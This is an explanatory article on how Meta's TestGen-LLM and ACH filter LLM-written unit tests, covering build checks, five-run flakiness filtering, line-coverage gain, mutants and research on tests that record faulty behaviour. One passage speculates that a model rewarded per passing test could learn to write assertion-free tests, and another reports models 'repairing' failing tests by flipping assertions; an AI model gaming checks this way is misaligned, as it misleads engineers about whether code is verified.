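# How Meta's TestGen-LLM and ACH filter tests written by language models

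## Unit tests, planted faults and Meta's reasons for filtering

TestGen-LLM and ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) are Meta systems that generate software tests with large language models. In both systems, a model proposes tests, conventional programs run a fixed series of checks on each one, and engineers see only the tests that pass. Both systems require a test to run reliably. TestGen-LLM also requires it to reach code that no existing test reaches, while ACH requires it to detect a deliberately planted fault that every existing test misses.

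### A function, a test and a planted fault

A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of a larger program and checks the result. The early results from both systems concern Kotlin, a programming language common in Android apps, in which much of the code comes in units called classes. The class under test is the production code that a test checks, and the test class is the file of tests that checks it. Suppose that a social media app contains the following function, invented for illustration, which decides whether a person may see a post:

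```kotlin
fun canView(viewer: User?, post: Post): Boolean {
    if (viewer == null)
        return false
    return viewer.id in post.audience
}
```

If `viewer` is null, meaning that nobody has logged in, the function returns false. Otherwise it returns true when the viewer's identifier is in the post's audience and false when it is not. The test class holds a single test, for a viewer who has permission:

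```kotlin
@Test
fun permittedViewerSeesPost() {
    val ana = User(id = 1)
    val post = Post(audience = setOf(1, 2))
    assertTrue(canView(ana, post))
}
```

The last statement is an assertion, which makes the test fail unless its condition holds. Without it, the test would still run `canView` but would not check the result.

Every assertion relies on a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether the behaviour a test observes is correct. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, define the oracle as a function that gives the result each test ought to have on each version of the code. A failure is a true positive if the test ought to fail and a false positive if it ought to pass. A test that passes when it ought to fail is a false negative. In practice, the oracle is often hard to determine. For example, the code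 of `canView` doesn't establish whether a visitor who has not logged in should see a post that its author has made public, and two engineers may disagree about it.

Automated tools therefore rely on easier substitutes. The implicit oracle treats a crash or an uncaught exception as wrong under any specification. It requires no knowledge of the product, but it cannot detect that `canView` has returned `true` for the wrong person. The regression oracle takes the present version of the code as the standard for later versions. A regression test passes on today's code, and engineers keep it so that it will fail if a later change alters the behaviour. TestGen-LLM and ACH both produce regression tests, which cannot expose a fault that the code already contains. For example, if the code wrongly turns logged-out visitors away from public posts, a generated test that asserts `false` for such a visitor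 will pass and record the mistake as expected behaviour.

Line coverage is the share of code lines that the tests execute. The existing test runs the null check and the final return statement but never reaches `return false`, so it covers two of the three lines in the body of `canView`. Coverage is easy to measure and shows which lines are untested, but it shows much less about the lines that the tests do reach. If an engineer accidentally replaced the final line with `return true`, every logged-in user could read every post. The existing test would execute that line and still pass, because Ana was entitled to see the post anyway.

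A copy of the code with a small fault planted on purpose, such as this one, is a mutant. A test kills a mutant when it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The missing test here would create a user, Ben, who is outside the audience, and assert that `canView` returns false:

```kotlin
assertFalse(canView(ben, post))
```

This assertion holds for the original function and fails for the mutant. Ben's test executes the same two lines as Ana's, so it kills a mutant without adding line coverage. An equivalent mutant changes the function's text but not its behaviour, so no test can kill it. Replacing `viewer.id in post.audience` with `post.audience.contains(viewer.id)` produces an equivalent mutant.

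Researchers have studied mutation testing for five decades, mostly to grade tests that people had already written. The usual tools apply fixed rules, such as reversing a condition or changing an arithmetic operator, and produce very large numbers of mutants. According to Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025), companies rarely adopted the method partly because running all the mutants took so much computing and the mutants were often unrealistic. Meta's announcement of ACH notes that engineers also had to write the killing tests by hand. In ACH, a language model writes both the mutant and the test, starting from a description of a concern such as messages reaching the wrong people.

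### Generating many candidates and discarding most

Language models write tests quickly, but the quality varies. A candidate may not compile, may assert something untrue about the code, or may repeat an existing test under another name. In *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) counted every attempt by TestGen-LLM to produce a new test during its first deployments, in late 2023. About 4% of the attempts produced a test that passed every check, so an engineer reading the raw output of that year's models would have gone through about 24 failures for each test that passed. Meta's central repository was receiving well over 100,000 code submissions a week, and at that scale even a small nuisance per submission takes up a lot of engineers' time.

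Meta calls its remedy "Assured LLM-based software engineering". In *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering*, Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues (2024) ask how a model could improve code independently of a human while guaranteeing that the new code keeps the properties of the old and improves on it measurably and verifiably. They borrow their answer from genetic improvement, in which a program generates many variants of existing software and keeps those that do better on some measure. Here a language model generates the variants, and each filter passes or rejects them. When code fails, the system may try to repair it or send the model a new request; otherwise it discards the code. A human is involved only at the end, to review the finished code.

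This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to trust the model. The filter checks that each test compiles and passes, regardless of which model wrote it. A better model changes how many tests get through, but they still have to meet the same criteria. The filter guarantees only the properties it measures.

Checking takes time, so it suits some uses of language models better than others. A code-completion tool has about a second before the programmer notices the wait, which is too little time to rebuild an app and run its tests. A tool that proposes finished tests can take far longer. Harman and colleagues estimate that the first human response to a proposed code change typically takes close to eight hours, so a check that finishes within that time doesn't delay anyone.

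TestGen-LLM and ACH submit the tests that survive filtering to ordinary code review as "diffs", Meta's term for code changes submitted for review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes the usual process. A developer submits the diff with a description and a test plan and asks one or more colleagues to review it. The change typically also goes through automated testing and a staged release before full deployment. A TestGen-LLM diff contains one new test and a measurement of the coverage it adds, while an ACH diff explains the kind of fault the test catches and shows the mutant as an example. During review, an engineer decides whether the behaviour recorded in the test is the behaviour the product should have, which the filters cannot judge.

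### Why adding tests is an easy case

Letting a model rewrite `canView` itself would be risky, because a careless edit could break other parts of the app that depend on its answers. Adding a test to the test class is far safer. Both systems leave the existing tests in place, and the first of the two guarantees then follows almost by definition. Let L(T) be the set of lines that a collection of tests T executes, and let F(T) be the set of faults that would make at least one of those tests fail. Adding a new test t removes nothing from either set, so the enlarged collection covers at least as much code as before and reveals at least as many faults.

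Harman and colleagues limit the argument to cases where no existing test depends on the new one. If a new test emptied a list of users that Ana's test also used, Ana's test could start failing for reasons unrelated to `canView`.

The second guarantee, measurable improvement, is also easier to provide for tests than for most code. Engineers can show that a test adds something by counting the newly covered lines or by running the test against a mutant that every other test misses, whereas showing that an edit has made an app faster requires reliable timings over a realistic range of inputs.

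The argument covers code coverage and fault detection, but a collection of tests can get worse in other ways. Every test takes time to run and needs attention when the code changes. Suppose the app's owners decide to let logged-out visitors read public posts. A test asserting that `canView` returns false for a null viewer and a public post would then fail, even though the change was intended, and an engineer would have to find out why and rewrite or delete it. Meta (2026) names false alarms and maintenance among the main burdens of conventional tests, and argues that both grow as AI agents speed up coding. A useless test therefore does some harm even when it cannot reduce coverage, which gives Meta a reason to filter for added value as well as correctness.

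### From test-a-thons to individual code changes

Meta began planning TestGen-LLM in the spring of 2023 and developed it in the summer and autumn. The published deployment results cover 29 October to 29 December 2023. They come largely from three test-a-thons, two for Instagram and one for the Facebook app. In a test-a-thon, a group of Meta engineers spends a few days concentrating on writing or reviewing tests.

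ACH came a year later. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports on its deployment between 28 October and 31 December 2024 across Facebook Feed, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and Meta's headsets and other devices. ACH first plants faults, then uses a slightly modified TestGen-LLM to write tests. That deployment focused on privacy, but engineers can apply the method to any concern they can describe in words.

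Both systems write what Harman and colleagues call hardening tests, which pass when they are generated and stay in the code base to detect future faults. In 2025 the same researchers proposed the harder task of generating catching tests, which are meant to fail on a proposed change because it contains a fault. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that attempt this and have run in production since September 2025. They generate tests for individual diffs that another program has flagged as high-risk, and look for tests that pass on the code before the change and fail on the code after it. These tests never enter the code base, so engineers don't have to maintain them, and they hear of one only when it appears to have found something. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) presented the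 approach as operating "at full scale".

Meta kept using TestGen-LLM for some time after the newer systems appeared. Becker and colleagues write that Meta had by then used and regularly updated it for two years. However, its published survival rates were measured with models from 2023, and those of ACH with a model from 2024. Models have improved so much since then that neither set of figures is a good guide to how many of a current model's tests would pass the same filters.

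### Passing a check and being useful

The filters themselves have aged less than the figures, because they raise a problem for anyone who judges tests written by a model. A mechanical check measures something that usually accompanies a good test, and a poor test may have it too. Consider a new test for `canView` whose only statement is this:

```kotlin
canView(null, post)
```

It compiles and passes every time. It also executes `return false`, the one line that Ana's test missed, so it raises line coverage of the function body from two thirds to 100%. But the test would still pass if someone changed that line to `return true` and opened every post to logged-out visitors. Because it has no assertion, it relies solely on the implicit oracle and can fail only if the code throws an exception.

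TestGen-LLM produced such a test at the Instagram test-a-thon of November 2023. It submitted 17 diffs, and the one that did not enter the code base contained a test without an assertion. The test called a function that engineers had only partly written, and the model left a "TODO" comment in place of the assertion. The test passed every filter because it extended coverage, and a human reviewer had to stop it. Harman and colleagues note more generally that a test with an assertion equivalent to `Assert(True)`, which holds whatever the code does, can cover new lines but never reveal a fault.

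ACH's requirement is harder to satisfy with a test that has no assertion, since such a test can kill a mutant only when the mutant crashes. But a test can kill a mutant that doesn't resemble any mistake an engineer would make. Passing the filters therefore shows only that a test has the measured property, and the number of useful tests may be much smaller than the number that pass.

Neither the TestGen-LLM paper nor the ACH paper reports training a model against its filters. Alshahwan and colleagues ran TestGen-LLM on two general-purpose models built inside Meta, and Foster and colleagues used Meta's publicly released Llama 3.1 70B without fine-tuning it for the task. The TestGen-LLM team did use filter results to choose a default model, prompt and temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output), and this is a mild form of optimisation towards passing. The two deployments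 are therefore evidence about selecting tests from a model's output, not about training a model on a reward. Under selection alone, a test without an assertion gets through about as often as the model happens to write one that meets the other conditions. A model rewarded for each passing test could learn to write such tests more often if they were the easiest way to pass, but neither team measured whether this would happen.

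## Building and passing five times

TestGen-LLM prompts a model for a whole test file rather than a single test. Its default prompt includes the existing test class and the class under test, and asks for an extended test class with higher coverage. TestGen-LLM extracts the new tests from the reply, rebuilds the test class with them, compiles it and runs it. It discards any test that fails on its first run, and then any test that does not pass all five runs. The remaining tests go on to the coverage check. ACH also requires its tests to build and to pass consistently.

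### From the model's reply to a test that compiles

Extracting the tests lets TestGen-LLM judge each one separately. An early version judged only the extended test class as a whole. Alshahwan and colleagues tried it by submitting eight diffs for review. One diff improved its test class but contained four tests that differed only superficially, so most of the new tests were redundant. The reviewers wanted a guarantee for each test, so the team changed the tool. Judging tests one at a time takes longer but makes it easier to combine tests from different models and prompts in one test class.

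The build filter then compiles each test within the app's existing infrastructure. A test that compiles has no syntax errors, and everything it refers to exists. If a model invents a property such as `post.isPublic`, which the `Post` class does not have, the compiler rejects the test. But a test can compile even if its assertion is false. For example, a test compiles whether it asserts that `canView` returns true or false for a given viewer.

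In Meta's evaluation of late 2023, 75% of test classes gained at least one new test that built, and 57% gained at least one that also passed reliably. Compilation was still a problem for 2025 models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven of them write tests for correct Java methods. On average, 21% of the tests did not compile (range 14% to 33%). These models had no existing test class to imitate, so their task was somewhat harder than TestGen-LLM's.

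### What five passes show

A test that passes once may have passed by luck. Flaky tests waste engineers' time because their failures look like faults in the code and have to be investigated before they can be dismissed. TestGen-LLM looks for flaky tests in the most common way, by running the same test repeatedly on the same code.

If a test fails with probability q on each run, independently of the others, it passes all five runs with probability (1 − q)⁵. The last column below gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

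| Chance of failing on each run | Chance of passing all five runs | Runs needed to expose it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five runs therefore remove nearly all the tests that fail half the time, but keep most of those that fail one time in ten and almost all of those that fail one time in a hundred. Once in the code base, a test of the last kind will raise about ten false alarms for every thousand diffs it runs on. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) estimates that engineers would need about 170 reruns to be 95% confident that a test is not flaky, excluding tests whose results depend on the order in which they run.

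Alshahwan and colleagues describe a test that passes this filter as "guaranteed to provide reliable signal for regression testing". The calculation supports a weaker claim. The filter guarantees that the test passed five times on one version of the code, which makes frequent failures unlikely but is only weak evidence against occasional ones. Five is still an understandable choice because, although unit tests run quickly, running each of tens of thousands of candidates 299 times would take about 60 times as much computation.

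More runs would not solve the whole problem, because the runs are not really independent. Repeating a test on one machine within a short time holds constant many of the conditions that make tests unreliable. For example:

- A test that creates a post with a fixed expiry date passes every time until that date arrives.
- A test that relies on data left behind by another test passes as long as the two run in the same order.
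- A time limit that is generous on an idle machine may be too short on a busy one.

Meta defines a flaky test as one whose results vary in an entirely identical environment. Some of these tests are not flaky by that definition, but they still waste engineers' time. Some tools look for such tests by changing the conditions. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) describes one that shuffles the order of the tests and two that alter the test environment.

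Generated tests have this problem at least as often as human-written ones. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, adapted TestGen-LLM's approach to four database systems, including SAP's commercial HANA and the open-source MySQL. They had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, extend more than 5,000 test files, and ran the tests repeatedly. The share of flaky tests was slightly higher among the new tests than the existing ones. Of 115 flaky tests they inspected by hand, 72 (63%) expected results in an order that the software does not guarantee. For instance, a database query with no sorting instruction may return its rows in the same order on five runs and in a different order a month later.

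Berndt and colleagues also found that models copy flakiness from the tests they are given. When the researchers planted a flaky assertion in an existing test, it reappeared in two thirds of the new tests for HANA and half of those for MySQL. This matters for TestGen-LLM because all its prompts include the existing test class, and Meta's engineers liked that the new tests followed its style. It is unknown how often TestGen-LLM's own tests were flaky because, as Berndt and colleagues point out, Meta's published figures combine tests that failed every time with tests that failed only sometimes.

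### Why failing tests are thrown away

A test that fails every time is not flaky, and it may be the most valuable test in the batch because it may have exposed a fault in the code. But the test's assertion may be wrong instead, and running the test again does not show which. TestGen-LLM cannot decide automatically because it has no oracle for the behaviour that Meta wants. Alshahwan and colleagues thought a wrong assertion was more likely and wanted a fully automatic process, so TestGen-LLM discards every failing test.

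Suppose that the null check in `canView` contains a serious mistake:

```kotlin
fun canView(viewer: User?, post: Post): Boolean {
    if (viewer == null)
        return true     // should be false
    return viewer.id in post.audience
}
```

Anyone who is not logged in can now read a post meant for two people. A model might propose either of these assertions:

```kotlin
assertFalse(canView(null, post))   // correct, but fails
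assertTrue(canView(null, post))    // wrong, but passes
```

TestGen-LLM would discard the test that exposes the leak. It would keep the test that treats the leak as correct, because that test compiles, passes five times and reaches a line that no other test reaches. The outcome depends only on whether the test agrees with the code:

| | Test asserts `false` | Test asserts `true` |
|---|---|---|
| Code returns `false` (correct) | Kept | Discarded |
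| Code returns `true` (faulty) | Discarded | Kept |

Experiments with an obvious remedy, using a language model as the oracle, have been discouraging, even though a model can infer a function's purpose from its name and comments. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) examined tests for 24 Java repositories and found that the models' assertions mostly captured what the program did rather than what it was supposed to do. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) made the task easier by giving models explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger the faults. The resulting tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults, and the researchers concluded that people have to check the oracle.

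### The Regression Only Trap

Regression tests cannot find existing faults, whether the latest change introduced them or they have been there for years. Harman and colleagues call this the "Regression Only Trap".

A hardening test can be weak or strong. A weak one passes today and would rightly fail on at least one possible later version. A strong one meets the same conditions, and its pass today is also correct. The test asserting `true` for a logged-out viewer is weak but not strong. It offers some protection because it would rightly fail if a later change made `canView` crash when the viewer is null, but it passes today only because the code is wrong.

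Such a test gives engineers false confidence in the code. It also makes the fault harder to fix, because an engineer who corrects the null check will see the test fail, as though the correction had broken something. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey co-written by members of the TestGen-LLM team, had already warned that generated tests could hinder repairs in this way.

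A test can also miss an existing fault because its assertion is too loose. In an example from Harman and colleagues, a new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers, but a fault leaves it with no list. The Python test asserts `not locs`, where `locs` is the list. This condition holds whether the list is empty or missing, so the test passes on the faulty code. It will also pass on the corrected code, and it will still pass if the fault returns.

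In its defence, Meta says it never meant these tests to find existing faults, and that it relies on code review to stop tests that record wrong behaviour. Harman and colleagues estimate that an engineer may need only seconds to confirm that a test should pass, and they consider it risky to add tests without this check. They accept that reviewers will miss some bad tests, but note that human-written tests carry the same risk.

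This position is reasonable for code that has run in production for years, where most of the behaviour is probably intended, but less convincing for new code. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors also include Harman, draw the same distinction in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. They expect generated tests to protect mature code well but to "bake in" errors when the code is still immature. The Instagram test-a-thon of November 2023 fell between these cases, because its organisers chose products whose code engineers had recently restructured. Restructuring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, but if it had introduced a fault, a test generated afterwards could have recorded the fault as the expected result.

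The defence also relies on a reviewer who sees only part of the evidence. In the `canView` example, the discarded test that asserted the opposite would have been a useful warning, but TestGen-LLM does not show it to anyone.

### Tests generated from faulty code

In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) took 287 faulty programs by students on an introductory Python course, along with a correct solution to each assignment, and had several tools write tests for the faulty programs. One of the tools, CoverAgent, is an open-source program inspired by TestGen-LLM. It discards tests that fail and keeps those that add coverage.

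CoverAgent produced a set of tests for every program. All 287 sets passed on the faulty code, as the design requires, but 171 (60%) failed on the correct solution. CoverAgent had also rejected 470 candidates that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, as a test that finds a bug should.

Mathews and Nagappan compared this with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time wrote tests without running them. Only 12 of its 287 sets (4%) passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one, and they concluded that filtering might be counterproductive. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because only 27 of Copilot's sets passed on the faulty programs at all. The 12 bad sets are 44% of those 27, so discarding the sets that failed would have raised Copilot's percentage from 4% to 44% without making any test worse. The real harm from such a filter would have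 been the loss of 194 sets that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

The same thing can happen with professional code. For more than three years, SymPy, a widely used mathematics library, had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. When Mathews and Nagappan ran CoverAgent and a similar tool on the faulty version, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

Faulty code also affects which tests a model writes, so filtering is only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the tests that eleven models wrote when given either correct or incorrect code. On one set of short programming problems, where the models also saw a description of the task, 80% of the tests were accurate with correct code and 57% with incorrect code. For real bugs from open-source projects, the tests detected 13.5% when the model had seen correct code and 7.1% when it had seen the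 faulty version.

Huang and colleagues also counted the tests that passed on the incorrect code, to measure how far the models had been misled. Zhao and colleagues object that this count includes many good tests. Faulty code usually gives the right answer for most inputs. The version of `canView` above is wrong only for logged-out viewers, so correct tests that Ana can see the post and that Ben cannot will both pass on it. Zhao and colleagues call a test "misguided" only if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one, and "effective" if it does the reverse.

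Zhao and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with its correction. They selected 318 methods affected by 233 bugs. Eleven models wrote tests for each method, once from the faulty code and once from the corrected code, and the researchers ran every test on both versions. They used two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making thirteen configurations. Each configuration produced about 3,500 tests from each version of the code, and the percentages below are shares of all those tests.

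| Average per configuration | Model saw faulty code | Model saw corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided tests | 138 (3.84%) | 16 (0.46%) |
| Effective tests | 104 (2.98%) | 304 (8.51%) |

Showing a model the faulty code made misguided tests about eight times as common and cut the number of effective tests by two thirds. One bug was in a method that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The method wrongly returned false when Java stored the same text in two different types of object. A model that saw this code wrote a test asserting that the method should return false in that case.

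The results also support the objection to Huang and colleagues' earlier measure, which would have counted every test that passed on the faulty code as misguided. Of those tests, 94% also passed on the corrected code, and only 6% were misguided.

Zhao and colleagues did not apply Meta's filters, but for an average configuration in their experiment, a rule of keeping only passing tests would have kept all 138 misguided tests and discarded all 104 effective ones. Every method in the experiment contained a known bug, however, so misguided tests would be much rarer in an ordinary code base.

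The same figures support Meta's decision to distrust failing tests. When the models saw faulty code, about 16% of their tests compiled but failed on both versions because they expected behavior that neither version had, while only about 3% were effective. So even when every method had a bug, roughly five out of six failing tests were wrong. In mostly correct code, the proportion would be even higher, and engineers who received every failing test would spend most of their time on false alarms.

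More capable models had the same problem. The configurations that wrote the most effective tests from corrected code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. Reasoning models produced misguided tests more often than the others (4.6% against 2.9%), possibly because a model that follows code more accurately also reproduces the code's mistakes more accurately. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

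Letting a model repair its failing tests can make the tests worse. Over three rounds, Zhao and colleagues gave models the error messages and asked for revised tests. When the prompt contained faulty code, this added an average of 32 misguided tests and only 18 effective ones. If a model is told that `assertFalse(canView(null, post))` failed, the easiest repair is to change `False` to `True`. TestGen-LLM at least avoids this by discarding failing tests.

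Hiding the code from the test writer did help. Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what each faulty method was meant to do, then gave the test writer that description instead of the method. The share of misguided tests fell from 3.8% to 2.7%, and the share of effective tests rose from 3.0% to 4.5%. When they asked the model to look for mistakes before writing its description, 1.9% of tests were misguided and 5.0% were effective. Giving the test writer both the description and the faulty code made little difference.

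Meta had tried something similar for another reason. One of TestGen-LLM's four prompts included the existing test class but not the class under test, and it produced some useful tests that the other prompts missed. Alshahwan and colleagues did not measure whether those tests were less likely to record faults as correct behaviour. If they were, TestGen-LLM would have kept fewer misguided tests, but it would still have discarded the additional effective ones, because an effective test fails on the code as it stands. Meta's later systems for catching faults in new diffs keep some failing tests for this reason.

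## Coverage gain and the weak tests it accepts

A test that builds and passes five times may still only repeat what an existing test does. TestGen-LLM's last filter therefore measures line coverage and keeps a candidate only if it executes at least one line that no existing test with the same build target executes. A build target is a group of files that the build system compiles together, and at Meta the test classes in one directory usually share one.

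A line in `canView` doesn't count as new coverage for a candidate if any other test in the directory already runs it, even a test of a different class. Tests in other directories are ignored, so a line can count as new even if one of them runs it. The new line can be in any file, inside or outside the class under test.

### Measuring tests one at a time

Measuring each test separately removes repeats like the four nearly identical tests in the early trial diff. Once the first of the four is added to T, the other three cover no new code.

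Later versions also compare the text of the tests. Alshahwan and colleagues noticed that both of their models often repeated a test under another name, possibly because the team mostly ran them at temperature zero, where a model's output varies least. Two generated tests were either almost word-for-word copies or very different, so checking for identical test bodies was enough. This check takes far less computation than building a test and running it five times. Qodo's *We created the first open-source implementation of Meta’s TestGen–LLM* reports a similar problem with the open-source CoverAgent. Models kept proposing tests that the program had already rejected, so the developers listed the rejected tests in the prompt.

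Counting lines is a crude way to measure coverage. Suppose that an engineer had written `canView` more compactly:

```kotlin
fun canView(viewer: User?, post: Post): Boolean {
    return viewer != null && viewer.id in post.audience
}
```

This version behaves exactly like the original, but its body has only one line, and Ana's test already executes it. A test checking that a logged-out visitor sees nothing would add no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM would discard it. Branch coverage, which records whether each condition has been both true and false, would show that `viewer != null` had never been false. JaCoCo, the coverage tool Meta used, can measure branch coverage, but Meta could not collect it at the scale it needed. As a result, whether TestGen-LLM accepts a test depends partly on how an engineer laid out the code.

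### The four prompts

Late in 2023 the team ran TestGen-LLM on 86 Instagram test classes, 55 from Reels and 31 from Stories, using two of Meta's internal models and four prompts. The last column below shows how many of the successful tests came from one prompt alone.

| Prompt | What the model received | What the prompt requested | Tests found by no other prompt (first model, second model) |
|---|---|---|---|
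| `extend_coverage` | Test class and class under test | Tests that increase coverage | 2, 5 |
| `corner_cases` | Test class and class under test | Tests for missed corner cases that also increase coverage | 1, 1 |
| `extend_test` | Test class only | Tests for extra corner cases | 1, 2 |
| `statement_to_complete` | Test class and class under test | The rest of a text that introduces an extended test class | 0, 2 |

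The first model produced 13 tests that passed every filter and improved 15% of the test classes. The second produced 16 and improved 19%. Together they improved 25%, about a third more than the second model alone. The team made the second model and `extend_coverage` the defaults, but engineers could choose other settings or combine the results of both models.

None of the four prompts mentions assertions or expected results. The models could copy assertions from the existing test class, but the instructions were about covering code.

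### Shares of classes and shares of attempts

Across both models and all four prompts, 75% of the 86 test classes gained a test that built, 57% gained one that also passed reliably, and 25% gained one that also added coverage. So more than half of the classes with a reliable new test had none that covered a previously uncovered line.

Alshahwan and colleagues present the same three percentages as shares of test cases in the abstract, and they describe 25% as the success rate per test case when they discuss future work. In the detailed results, they count classes instead, and they explain in a footnote why the distinction matters. TestGen-LLM can make many attempts to extend one class, and the class counts if one succeeds. At the best temperature settings, only about 4% of the tests the models proposed in this experiment passed every filter, so 25% cannot be the share of tests.

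The confusion has affected comparisons with other work. Qodo reports that one generated test in four passed in "highly controlled cases". Alshahwan and colleagues compare their 57% with earlier results of 29% and about one third, which were shares of individual tests. A tool that makes many attempts per class and is scored by class will look much better than one scored on every attempt.

The deployment figures for November and December 2023 count attempts. An attempt succeeded if its test passed every filter. Tests that TestGen-LLM had added earlier counted as existing tests.

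| Platform | Attempts | Successes | Yield per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8,996 | 490 | 5.4% |
| Instagram | 23,535 | 831 | 3.5% |
| Both | 32,531 | 1,321 | 4.1% |

Alshahwan and colleagues suggest that the yield was higher on Facebook because it had about ten times as much human-written Kotlin test code for the models to learn from. They also point out that each test added to the code base leaves fewer uncovered lines for the next one, which makes the task harder for heavily used temperature settings. The same effect could equally explain the difference between the platforms, because Instagram had more than twice as many attempts and its December test-a-thon covered the same directories as the one in November. A falling yield therefore need not indicate a worse model.

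TestGen-LLM improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes Meta applied it to, or about 10%. The abstract gives 11.5%, and the paper does not explain the difference. TestGen-LLM made an average of about 16 attempts per class. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, about half of the classes would have gained a test, so the successes probably clustered in classes that were easy to extend.

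Even the figure of 196 is uncertain. It may count accepted tests rather than classes in which a test passed the filters, because engineers accepted 16, 36 and 144 diffs in the three test-a-thons, a total of 196, and each diff contained one test. There were also far fewer diffs (339) than successful attempts (1,321).

These yields come from 2023 models, and newer models do better at the early stages. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4, write test files for 895 complex Java functions under four prompting strategies. Of the 14,320 files, 90.0% compiled and 80.3% also ran successfully. The researchers had packaged each function to run by itself, which makes compilation easier than in an app with tens of millions of lines of code.

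Coverage gain is still a hard requirement to meet. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor and colleagues (2026) studied changes proposed by coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. When agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised coverage of the changed code in only 35.9% of Java cases and 22.5% of Python cases. Existing tests already covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, so the low Python figure cannot be mainly due to a lack of uncovered code.

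### One test with 1,326 lines

The filter requires one new line and sets no higher target. In the Instagram test-a-thon of November 2023, TestGen-LLM's 17 tests covered 1,460 new lines in total, an average of 86 per test. But one test accounted for 1,326 of them, and six tests added a single line each. The median was 2.5 lines. (A median of 17 whole numbers cannot be 2.5, so this figure probably leaves out one of the tests.)

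That one test changes how TestGen-LLM compares with people by lines covered. Alshahwan and colleagues rank the ten most productive test writers at the event by number of tests, and TestGen-LLM is sixth. Ranked by lines covered, it would be first, ahead of an engineer who wrote 40 tests and covered 1,047 lines. Without that test, it would have covered 134 lines and come last.

The largest gain came from a test that called a method no test had called before. It reached code in 28 files that had no coverage and extended the coverage of 13 more. A test that runs code in 41 files is unlikely to check most of what that code does, but every line it runs counts as covered. The smallest gain, a single early return, may have been just as useful. Early returns, like the null check in `canView`, often handle special cases that people tend to forget. The team inspected all 17 tests by hand and found that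 each covered at least one valid corner case, such as a null value or an empty list. This is good evidence that the filter finds gaps in existing tests, but it does not show that the new tests check the results.

### Reaching a line without checking the result

The `canView` example shows how the filter can prefer a weak test to a strong one. Suppose that Ana's test is the only existing test, that the function has its original layout, and that a model proposes three more tests in this order:

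| Candidate | New line reached | Verdict | What the test could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `canView(null, post)` | `return false` | Kept | A crash |
| `assertFalse(canView(null, post))` | None | Discarded | Posts opened to logged-out visitors |
| `assertFalse(canView(ben, post))` | None | Discarded | Posts opened to people outside the audience |

All three tests compile and pass every time, but TestGen-LLM keeps only the one that checks nothing. That test covers the last uncovered line of `canView`, so the better test for a logged-out visitor then adds no coverage and is rejected. If the model had proposed those two tests in the opposite order, TestGen-LLM would have kept the one with the assertion. Ben's test fails the filter in any order, and this kind of loss is common. According to Becker and colleagues, about half of the tests that find simulated bugs add no coverage.

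A whole test suite can have the same weakness. If Ana's test also lost its assertion, the two remaining calls would cover 100% of `canView` without checking either answer. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) notes that tests can reach full line coverage without any meaningful assertion. Measuring branch coverage would not help because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a test can take every branch and ignore every result.

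A coverage filter does exclude one kind of empty test. Panta, one of the tools in Shi and colleagues' experiment, produced a placeholder containing only `assertTrue(true)` in 1,073 of its 3,580 files. The placeholder compiles and passes, but TestGen-LLM's coverage filter would discard it because it never calls the function under test.

Some tests pass the filter by covering code that hardly needs testing, because line coverage gives a line that returns a post's title the same weight as one that controls access to private posts. Engineers often leave getters, methods that only return a stored value, untested because little in them can go wrong. A test that calls one can therefore easily add coverage. Reviewers rejected one such test in December 2023. The team also withdrew two diffs because the files they covered were unimportant.

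Other tests gain coverage outside the class they are meant to test. Unit tests usually replace the surrounding parts of a program with simple stand-ins called mocks. If a test of `canView` needs a post, it can create one directly, as Ana's test does. A poorly isolated test might load the post through the app's real storage code. It could then execute hundreds of untested lines in that code and pass the filter without checking anything new about `canView`. It would also fail whenever the storage code broke, and an engineer would have to find out why a permissions test had failed.

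Alshahwan and colleagues see coverage outside the class under test as a possible sign of inadequate mocking, but note that it can be valuable when the code is hard to reach in any other way. They also expect the repeated runs to remove some of the tests that produce it, since tests that rely on real components are more likely to be flaky. They planned to alert reviewers when most of a test's new coverage lay outside that class.

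### Meta's defence and a cheap check

Alshahwan and colleagues call line coverage an "expedient proxy" for improvement. They expected that requiring tests to kill mutants would work better, but thought it would take too much computing at Meta's scale. Coverage still gave reviewers a precise, verifiable claim about each test, which engineers said made the tests easier to accept. In the results for the 86 classes, the coverage requirement also removed many tests that passed reliably but added no coverage.

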